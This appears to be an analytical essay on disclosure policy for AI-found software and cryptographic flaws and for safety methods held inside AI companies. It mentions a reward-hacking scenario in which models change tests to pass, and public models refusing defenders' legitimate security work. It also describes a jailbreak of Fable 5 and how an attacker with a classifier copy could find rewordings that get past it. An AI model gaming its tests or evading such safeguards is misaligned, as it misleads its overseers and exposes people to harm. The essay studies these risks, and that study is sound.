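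Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the deadlines for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic will normally publish a serious flaw after 30 days instead of 90, or once a patch is out if that is sooner. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. The new deadline may lead vendors with spare engineers to patch faster, but volunteers won't have any more hours to work on patches, so Anthropic may end up publishing more unpatched flaws. It does promise to agree on a manageable pace before sending one project many reports.

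### OpenAI's version

OpenAI relied less on a fixed list of partners and more on checking applicants' identities. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates three levels of access with the React flaw that Lachlan Davidson found. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw. The version for approved defenders wrote one, along with a vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to defenders of critical infrastructure, ran the attack against a test target and retrieved information from it.

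GPT-5.5-Cyber was hardly better at hacking than GPT-5.5. OpenAI had mainly trained it to refuse less. The public model therefore already had nearly the same ability, and OpenAI was withholding only permission to use it. This works only as long as nobody gets around the public model's refusals.

Refusals also hinder defenders. Many had encountered them with the leading companies' models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). On 10 August OpenAI introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak. Blue gives approved defenders the general models with fewer safeguards, and Red adds models trained for security research. Applicants must prove who they are, accept monitoring and state what work they are authorised to do.

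OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results from a test of advanced requests, such as how to get around a login. The Red model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95% of them, while the general model completed 2% with Blue access and 1.5% without it. Blue is enough for reviewing code or testing a patch, but a defender who needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw is dangerous will usually need Red.

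Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed a more powerful model, Astra, because it had reached what the company calls critical hacking ability. A security version, GPT-6 Cyber, followed on 5 November. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, stresses that the company trained the model to stay within the limits a researcher sets. OpenAI gave it first to selected Red customers, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for an earlier model. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page offers defenders $1 billion in credits, ten times what Anthropic promised in April.

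### Claude Fable 5 and the June suspension

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was in the same class as Mythos, with safeguards meant to keep people from using it for attacks. Vetted partners got Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic hoped to share most of the model's abilities this way without sharing the dangerous ones.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to make sure it complied. Executive Order 14409, issued ten days earlier, had presented early government access as voluntary.

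The letter did not explain the government's concern. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards. As Anthropic described it, the method was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix any flaws. Defenders make the same request every day, so it is hard to write a safeguard that stops only attackers.

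Anthropic argued that the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too. It said that testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a general way around them, though it expected somebody to find one eventually. Officials may have had evidence they did not share, so this account covers only one side of the dispute.

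The government restored access in stages. In late June it let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), this covered around 100 organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

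MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that Anthropic first agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more with the government. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

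Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. If defenders have a head start of six and a half months, those 19 days were about a tenth of it. The actual loss was smaller, because Anthropic's other models stayed online.

### Allied governments and the NSA

Britain had early access for testing. Its AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on computer networks. The institute also helped test Fable's safeguards. In May, Anthropic said it would work with the US and allied governments to bring in more partners. Its Glasswing announcements don't name any government or company it turned down, so outsiders can't tell who asked for the model and didn't get it.

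The suspension showed that allied defenders also need the US government's permission. The order treated British and Japanese engineers the same as Russian ones, and the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American. A foreign water company that builds its defences around the model has to plan for losing access overnight.

The NSA may have used Mythos for attacks as well. On 5 June, the technology news site Tom's Hardware relayed a report's claim that the agency was doing so and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside it (Ferreira, 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). Anthropic had confirmed in April that it was discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials, but that does not confirm that the NSA used the model for attacks.

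If the report is accurate, the programme has users with opposite interests. Glasswing's partners want to patch every flaw that Mythos finds, while an agency spying through one of those flaws wants it to stay unpatched. Even if the VEP's board decides to disclose such a flaw, the charter does not require the agency to tell the vendor how the model found it or to help the vendor search for others.

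### How long the head start lasts

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and nobody can cut off their access. The date when such a model matches Mythos Preview is therefore a reasonable deadline for the defenders.

In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI estimated on 16 October that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. A lag of that length, counted from the launch of Mythos Preview on 7 April, would have ended between 7 October and 7 November. By 2 November, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects.

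That deadline is approximate. UK AISI estimated in July that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It warned that this estimate does not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged an earlier Z.ai model "significantly less capable" than the best closed American models.

The lag also depends on the task. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On a test of writing exploits, it scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. By August, the head start had almost disappeared for finding flaws but was still substantial for turning them into attacks.

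Attackers don't always need a model as good as Mythos. Firefox's developers add fixes to its public source code some time before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3, a weaker open model, had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim had to click only once. Faster patching therefore helps only if it also shortens the time between publishing a fix and updating users.

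Z.ai, too, gave selected security partners a short head start, letting them use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August. It planned to release the weights to everyone after two weeks of testing, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is about Anthropic's average time to repair one serious bug, so it is enough for a few urgent patches but not for hundreds. Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source projects.

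In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the newsletter writer Tom Uren (2026) thinks that such progress has made the dispute about access moot. He sided with the cybersecurity agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which had just warned organisations to prepare for faster attacks. He is right that restrictions cannot keep these abilities from attackers for good. But differential access only needs to delay attackers, and even a four-month delay would be valuable to a vendor that can patch in one month.

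The delay can also repeat with each new model. If defenders always get access first, they stay a few months ahead for as long as the leading companies keep their lead. But they have to search and patch their software again each time, and many were still working through the first set of findings when the next model arrived.

### Who decides which defenders come first

By June about 200 organisations had been offered Mythos Preview, but Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. A private company was therefore deciding who could search for their own flaws early and who would stay exposed. It published general criteria but described no way to appeal. Nobody outside Anthropic had a vote, whereas a government board that keeps a flaw secret at least has to hear from several departments.

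Anthropic's main reply is that the chosen defenders protect many others. When Apple or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, and Anthropic estimates that its first partners' software reaches billions of people. This is a good answer for browsers and operating systems, but the arrangement does little for a hospital that relies on a booking system written by a small local firm, because no Glasswing partner will look at that code.

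The company also argues that it had no safe way to include everyone. In May it said that no AI developer, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It offered other organisations weaker models and some of the search tools it had built for its partners. The release of Fable 5 a few weeks later suggests the company meant the restriction to be temporary, although Fable's safeguards still restrict some abilities a defender might want.

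Commercial advantage does not explain the choice of partners well. Google, which sells competing models, was in the first group, and Anthropic would earn more by selling access to more defenders. National advantage is harder to rule out. The April announcement cites these hacking abilities as a reason for the US and its allies to keep "a decisive lead" in AI. A government that shares this view might welcome slower patching in a rival country because it would gain from that country staying exposed.

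Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually take over such projects. The scheme's expansion in October made applying easier, but security teams still apply to Anthropic. The company also accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, under a law with clear and fair procedures. No such law existed in June, when the Commerce Department chose which defenders got Mythos 5 back first.

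## Weaknesses in encryption, where no single vendor can issue a fix

Glasswing's partners repaired mistakes in particular programs, and somebody was in charge of each program. Encryption can also fail because of a flaw in its mathematics. Thousands of products may use the same method, so a flaw in it weakens all of them, even if their programmers made no mistakes. Nobody owns the mathematics, so there is no vendor to tell first. The remedy is to move everyone to a different method, which takes years.

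### A stronger cipher, with no explanation

In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. Much of its strength came from eight fixed tables, called S-boxes, that help scramble the message.

The NSA examined the design before the government adopted it. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency worked with IBM to strengthen the tables. IBM's engineers disagreed about how much the NSA contributed. One remembered the tables coming back from Washington changed, while Walter Tuchman, who led the team, insisted that IBM had designed everything itself. Neither organisation would explain the tables, and some academics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them.

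In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a general method of attacking ciphers. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of its designers at IBM, explained why in a 1994 article, *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and Its Strength Against Attacks*. The IBM team had known about the method by 1974 and had designed the cipher's tables to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the design rules secret because publishing them would have revealed the method. Coppersmith wrote that revealing it would "weaken the competitive advantage the United States enjoyed over other countries" in cryptography.

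Everyone who used DES got the defence, but designers of other ciphers did not learn that they needed one. The Japanese telephone company NTT published the cipher FEAL in 1987, and Biham and Shamir's method later broke several versions of it. The United States stood to gain from foreign ciphers staying weak, so this was withholding for strategic advantage, even though American banks were better protected in the meantime.

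The arrangement also required users to trust the NSA, which had pressed for a shorter key while helping with the tables. According to the declassified history, the agency wanted 48 bits instead of 64, and the two sides settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so DES had 1/256 as many as a 64-bit version. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours by trying keys one after another.

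The suspicion about the tables was wrong, but a similar suspicion about Dual_EC_DRBG, a later standard for generating random numbers, was right. In *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, Cook (2026) recalls that the NSA put a backdoor into it. When the agency makes a change without explaining it, recipients cannot easily tell whether it is a repair or a backdoor.

### What a migration involves

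With DES, both sides needed the same secret key before they could communicate. Public-key cryptography, which most of the internet now uses, lets two strangers agree on a key over an open line. It also produces digital signatures, which prove that a website or a software update is genuine. Its most common versions, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, depend on mathematical problems that seem to require too much computation for an attacker to solve. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) points out that nobody knows for certain how hard these problems are.

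A large enough quantum computer would break both. NIST therefore standardised replacements in 2024, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to finish moving to this "post-quantum" cryptography by 2035, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

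An organisation first has to find every place where it uses the old encryption methods, including in equipment it bought from others. Then both ends of each connection need software that supports the new methods. Some military equipment stays in service for decades, and its owners may have to replace the hardware. NIST uses the term "crypto agility" for the ability to change algorithms without interrupting a working system, and says the move to post-quantum algorithms has shown how hard this is.

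Finally, everyone has to stop accepting the old method. This step matters most for signatures. Even after a website switches to ML-DSA, someone who can forge the old signatures can impersonate the site to any browser that still trusts them.

A software patch shuts an attacker out, but migration to a new cipher comes too late for messages that an adversary has already recorded. A spy agency can store encrypted traffic, such as diplomatic cables, today and read it once it can break the encryption.

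### The lattice papers

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview. One weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other worked on a simplified version of AES, the standard that replaced DES. Neither affected a system in use, so Anthropic could publish both without putting anyone at risk.

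By November, people on social media were claiming that AI had broken RSA. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi (2026) thinks much of the early talk came from misreading the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that AI companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that month made such claims easier to believe.

At the end of November, several leading cryptographers, including Dan Boneh of Stanford and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group. *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the group advises on how to disclose a break and communicate with the people affected. This is close to what CERT/CC does for software.

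On 30 November Anthropic published four papers about lattices. One described new ways for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and the other three supported the security of lattice-based encryption. The review group, which had seen the results in advance, found that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations even against the weakest settings of the new standards (Martin 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). The group found no new way for an ordinary computer to break lattice-based encryption in wide use.

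The papers therefore pose no practical threat. The group does expect researchers to improve the attack, and Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice the standards use. But any cryptographer can read the papers and judge the danger.

### The findings that stayed secret

Two days later, in a joint statement on a separate matter, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that American AI companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not name the companies or the cryptography, and said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told the owners of national security systems, which handle classified and military information, to speed up their migration immediately. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told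 Newsweek that such a warning was "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the advice within hours. British officials confirmed the next day that there was an undisclosed discovery, but said there was no immediate threat. In a short statement on 3 December that named no algorithms, NIST expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised an earlier date for retiring the old ones.

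On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the government had been referring to their work. The companies had found the weaknesses separately in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics of the older cryptography, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the government and the companies coordinated their messages that day after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

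The companies are withholding their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. They have set no date for publishing the methods and have not said how much an attack would cost or whether it needs a quantum computer. Without the discovery dates, outsiders cannot work out how long the government knew before it warned anyone. *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's cryptography research had been in a "holding pattern" since October, which hints at a gap of a month or more. The companies' statement did not include hashes like those that Carlini and colleagues published for unpatched software flaws, so the public cannot check later what the companies knew in December.

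At least some people at the two companies and in the US government know the details. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, says his company received a briefing but cannot share everything yet. The other companies that endorsed the warning may know less. The privacy researcher Soghoian's understanding, given in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), is that those who know have promised secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak out.

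### Instructions that work as clues

The public advice is to move to the post-quantum standards quickly, starting with the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own migrations in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA has told operators to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that websites, software publishers and cryptocurrencies commonly use. Larger versions of older methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, may serve as a stopgap.

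Within hours, people were reading this list for hints. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred that the very common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Hurst was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already required larger curves and longer RSA keys, and the agency would probably have listed them again anyway. Bruce Schneier then wrote that a reliable source had told him that P-256, one of the curves on Valsorda's list, was broken. He added that cryptographers use "broken" more broadly than other people do. They may use it for an attack that is faster than expected but still needs far too much computation to carry out.

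Other companies' plans give further hints about which method is weak. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) lists several new dates, including 15 March 2027, when Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting P-256 keys from the authorities that vouch for websites. None of this proves which method is weak, and Prince advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.

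Advice from the VEP's board about a flaw it is keeping secret can give the same kind of hint. But vaguer advice leaves a hospital with two old systems unsure which to replace first.

### How much to tell the public

Suppose users need M years to finish migrating and attackers need A years before they can use the weakness. If M is larger than A, working systems are exposed for M − A years. A message that an adversary recorded today and that must stay secret for ten years is exposed for 10 − A years, however fast its owner migrates. The mathematician Michele Mosca has proposed a similar comparison for planning against quantum computers.

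In the example below, nine years is roughly the time left until the 2035 deadline, and the other values of M and A are invented. A warning shortens the migration but also brings the attack forward by a year, because rivals start looking for the weakness.

| What the public learns | M | A | Exposure of working systems | Exposure of a ten-year secret recorded today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 years | 5 years | 4 years | 5 years |
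| A warning without the method | 3 years | 4 years | None | 6 years |
| The full method | 2 years | 0 years | 2 years | 10 years |

The warning works best for protecting systems in use, but is slightly worse for messages that somebody has already recorded. The companies and the government chose roughly this approach. Its success depends on people taking the warning seriously. If they needed six years to migrate instead of three, working systems would be exposed for two years, no better than if the companies had published everything.

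The result also changes if an attacker already has the method. In that case, A is zero in every row, and full publication leaves working systems exposed for two years instead of three. The agencies say there is no immediate and widespread threat, which suggests they don't think this has happened, but outsiders cannot check their reasons.

Another option is to name the affected algorithms but keep the method secret, so that organisations could replace the weakest systems first. The objection is that official confirmation would show every rival with a strong AI model where to search. This objection became weaker once Valsorda and Schneier published their views, which a capable state has surely read but a small company with no cryptographer probably hasn't. If their guess is right, withholding the names now confuses defenders more than it delays attackers. If the guess is wrong, it may be sending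 attackers in the wrong direction.

### The VEP's questions

Soghoian thinks the VEP probably does not apply to attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. The charter is also written as if there were a vendor to tell. NIST can change a standard, but it cannot update a bank's computers. The charter's questions are still useful for examining the case.

A few of these questions have easy answers. Nearly everyone, including the US government, relies on public-key cryptography, and a remedy already exists in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. NIST chose these algorithms because of quantum computers, before the new weaknesses were discovered, so studying them, unlike studying a software patch, reveals nothing about the weaknesses. The government could therefore recommend them to the whole world, including rivals, without disclosing the weaknesses.

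The public does not know how severe the weaknesses are. The statements are compatible with a wide range of attack costs, and an attack that costs $1,000 would call for very different decisions than one that costs $1 trillion. It is also unclear how likely others are to rediscover the weaknesses. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that others will too. But the two companies have not said whether they found the same ones, and finding them may take a model that no foreign company has yet.

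How widely and quickly users would adopt the fix depends on the system. About 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, usually together with an older method, so an eavesdropper would have to break both. Quantum-resistant signatures are further behind. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates to websites, aims to start offering certificates that use them in early February 2027.

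The intelligence value of an encryption weakness is hard to judge even in principle. A spy agency keeps the traffic it recorded before a migration, so it loses less from a public warning than from a software patch, and disclosure is easier to accept. But the agency also has a reason to delay the warning, since each extra month of traffic that uses the old encryption adds to its archive.

The public also does not know whether the NSA found the weaknesses before the companies did. Soghoian argues that if it did and kept quiet, earlier disclosure could have spared everyone a hurried and expensive migration. Such secrets can last. In the case of DES, 16 years passed between IBM's discovery of differential cryptanalysis and its publication. But no public evidence shows that the NSA hid the weaknesses the companies found.

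### Whether secrecy does more harm than the weakness

Prince defends secrecy by arguing that the researchers gave the industry time to act before anyone publishes a technique. The ordinary rules of coordinated disclosure offer little help here because the migration takes years, and a 30-day or 90-day deadline would not give users enough time.

Soghoian mainly complains that officials caused panic by saying so little. He fears something like the effort to fix computers before 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. A rushed change of encryption can take important systems offline, and he cites a recent outage at the US aviation regulator as an example of the disruption network changes can cause. Rob Joyce, who released the VEP's charter, thinks people are reading too much into the warnings. He calls the migration a strategic priority, not an emergency. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity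 experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

The dispute has since spread from the findings to the research itself. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter. According to Alspach, the measures under consideration include security clearances for people doing sensitive work and limits on what commercial AI users can discover. The government is reportedly concerned, among other things, that China could steal the research.

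*AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that companies and independent experts said such controls would hurt national security. Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried to break it and failed. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, a member of the review group, wants researchers to use advanced AI to test existing systems before attackers do, and to have backup methods ready.

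The NSA is also considering a requirement that researchers submit significant findings to it first. This would resemble China's rule for software flaws, except that under the Chinese rule a vendor can also learn of the flaw and start fixing it. Unless the NSA's rule named another recipient, such as NIST or the review group, the NSA, whose work includes reading foreign messages, could be the only organization told of a weakness.

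## Safeguards and safety research held inside AI companies

Replacing an encryption method takes years, but NIST had already chosen the replacement. The developer of an AI model that helps attackers, or that cheats at its work, may have no replacement ready. The defence may be a filter around the model or a better way of training the next one. Often one company finds a defence before its competitors and has to decide whether to tell them about it.

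### A weakness without a patch

React's developers fixed their library by changing some of its code, and websites worked as before once their operators installed the new version. An AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, that training sets. Engineers usually can't find the few weights behind a particular mistake and correct them.

In July 2022 security specialists, lawyers and officials met to discuss how weaknesses in AI models differ from ordinary software flaws. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports that repairing a model may require expensive retraining, which can also make it worse at ordinary tasks. Some weaknesses may have no repair at all, and a defence that works on one version of a model may fail on another. It also isn't always clear what counts as an attack, since somebody wearing sunglasses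 in front of a face-recognition camera may be trying to avoid recognition or may be wearing them for the sun. Musser and colleagues thought developers might leave models with known weaknesses online and concentrate on limiting the damage.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023, admits similar limits when describing its members' safeguards. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, so a reworded request may still succeed. Anyone who can retrain the model can undo the refusals, sometimes with only a few dozen examples.

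These limits weaken the usual argument for a disclosure deadline. Threatening to publish a software flaw after 90 days makes sense because most vendors can produce a patch in that time. If a developer has no fix for a trick that gets past its model's safeguards, publishing the trick at the deadline only spreads it to more people.

A finished defence also spreads slowly, because a rival AI company has to rebuild it for its own model, test it and pay to run it, whereas every React user could install the same patch. The rival may also learn something from the method that makes its model more capable, while a patch for React would not improve a competing library.

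### Shevlane and Dafoe's objection

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text. It withheld the largest versions at first because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security, and its critics also drew on that field. One of two master's students who rebuilt the model said that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing. Another team built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, so that others could learn to detect such text, and argued that attackers could easily build their own version.

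Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought that AI researchers were borrowing conclusions from software without checking whether they applied. They listed what determines whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. The benefit to attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, and whether knowing about a defence helps them get around it. The benefit to defenders depends on whether they would have found the knowledge themselves, how many people would start working on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

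Software flaws do well on most of these points. Attackers can often find a flaw on their own, a patch usually removes it completely, and many users receive updates automatically. Locks do worse, as a 2003 case showed. A computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

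AI misuse can be even harder to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, which a software update cannot change.

They add that a publication matters most to the many people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. A powerful state may not need the paper, and an amateur may not understand it. They also reject the excuse that somebody else will publish soon, and say a researcher should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

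They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out the wider benefits of open science, which might still justify publication.

One of their contrasts has weakened since 2020. They assumed that vendors can often patch a flaw within weeks, but most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by November 2026 still had no known patch. They also wrote mainly about research that gives people a new ability to do harm. Because a safeguard is meant to prevent harm, their questions may have different answers for safeguards, and the answers differ from one safeguard to another.

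### Trying the questions on a misuse classifier

A misuse classifier is an AI model, usually small, that checks the requests people send to a chatbot, and often the chatbot's answers too. It blocks harmful ones, such as those that would help somebody make a biological weapon. Suppose a company has a good classifier and is considering publishing it.

An attacker with a copy of the classifier could practise on it. As an invented example, suppose that one rewording in a thousand gets a forbidden request past the classifier. An attacker who has to test rewordings on the live service, and loses each account after five blocked attempts, would have about a 0.5% chance of success per account and would need about 200 accounts on average. With a copy, the same attacker could test 10,000 rewordings in private, find about ten that work and send only those, so the company would see no failed attempts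 that might alert it.

Grover's makers also ran its articles through a detector and discarded those it caught. The remaining articles were harder to detect unless the makers trained the detector on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe treat this as a reason not to make detectors freely available.

A company can publish how it built a classifier without publishing the classifier. Anthropic did this in January 2025. It wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, had an AI model produce many examples of each, and trained classifiers on the examples. In its tests, the classifiers cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4% and raised the computing needed to run the model by about 24%. A rival could use the published method to build its own classifiers, but an attacker would still have to test rewordings against the live service.

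A rival is probably also safer with its own version of a classifier, because a rewording that got past one of two identical classifiers would get past the other. Some classifiers use the activity inside a particular model instead of its text, so a rival could use the method for building them but not a copy.

Releasing safeguards openly can also work. Meta has openly released AlignmentCheck, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs that hidden instructions, such as those on a web page, have diverted the model from the user's request. Developers who run their own models need a tool they can install, and outsiders can find and report its weaknesses. The case for releasing the tool itself is stronger when many developers need it and few could build it.

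### Trying them on a method that reduces cheating

Developers train models partly by setting tasks and rewarding success. A model that must make a program pass a set of tests can sometimes earn the reward by changing the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking. Suppose a company finds a training method that halves how often models do this.

The case for publishing this method looks strong on most of the 2020 questions. A criminal has little use for it, and knowing about it doesn't help anyone attack a model. The people who need it are AI developers, who can understand a technical paper and are far fewer than telephone users. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe adapt their questions to accidents, with careless developers in place of attackers and fixing the technology itself as an important remedy.

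However, their analysis doesn't cover the rival's commercial gain. A model that cheats less finishes more real work, so customers will pay more for it, and its developer can use it to build the next model faster. This effect, called capability spillover, gives the company that found the method both a selfish and a public-spirited reason to hesitate to share it.

The benefit can outweigh the spillover. If the method reduces a rival's model's cheating from 10% of its tasks to 5%, and customers respond by giving the model 50% more work, total cheating still falls by a quarter. The work would have to double to cancel the improvement. A harder worry, which this calculation leaves out, is that more powerful models will arrive sooner and do kinds of damage that the method doesn't prevent.

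Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Its inventors meant it to make models follow human wishes, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell, and the profits paid for more powerful models. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether the method made AI safer overall, and the debate has continued since Paul Christiano, one of its pioneers, published a review of its effects in 2023.

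### The evidence that companies hoard safety methods

*On closed-door AI safety research*, the 2025 essay that coined the term "safety hoarding", collects much of the public evidence. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that many people at the company worked on safety but that most of their work "isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI did publish most of its research on the most serious risks, but added that colleagues might find it harder than he did to ignore objections. Steven Adler, a former employee, recalled meeting resistance on several projects.

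A former policy researcher told the essay's author that over the years it had become harder to get approval to publish, especially for a paper that described a problem without offering a solution. That suggests a fear of bad publicity more than a plan to keep rivals unsafe.

The evidence about Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, comes closer to showing a strategic motive. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to persuade several staff members before publishing. Former researchers said the company was particularly wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse or less safe than rival models.

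The rule seems to apply to generative AI papers in general, so it doesn't show that the company singles out safety methods. It also delays publication by only six months. That delay can still matter, because a competitor that begins training a new model every three months would train about two models without the delayed method.

Two Anthropic researchers gave the essay's author a more favourable account. One said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. The other said more recently that researchers were "generally very free to publish things" but weighed how useful a paper would be against the work of writing it.

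This testimony comes from a handful of people, some of whom are anonymous and some of whom may have left their companies unhappy. It is good evidence that safety work stays unpublished, but much weaker evidence of why. None of these people describes a particular safety method that a company kept secret to stay ahead and that would have protected a rival's users.

The most direct evidence of motive comes from a different industry, self-driving cars. Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people at self-driving car companies in 2025 about why the companies rarely shared crash data. Interviewees regarded safety knowledge as private property that gave their company an edge. "The data is the new gold," one said, because the first company to develop a solution would be the first to market. Interviewees also feared a form of spillover, in which the way a company collected and labelled its data would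 reveal the design of its AI models. Meanwhile, several companies were collecting much the same data with cars in the San Francisco Bay Area.

The comparison with AI companies is imperfect. A company generally can't put a driverless car on the road until it has persuaded regulators that the car is safe, so safety knowledge directly helps it enter the market. Most chatbots face no such test. The essay suggests that this may be why hoarding appeared earlier in cars.

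A reader of the essay raised a good objection to the idea that companies would hoard defences against catastrophe. A business buying an AI model cares whether the model will leak its data or ruin its accounts. It has little reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to cause a global disaster, because it would suffer from the disaster whichever company caused it. On this view, companies gain an edge only from methods that also prevent everyday failures. A method that prevents cheating would give them an edge, since a model that quietly changes its tests does its job badly, and this behaviour may also be an early sign of something worse.

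### Why a paper may stay in a drawer
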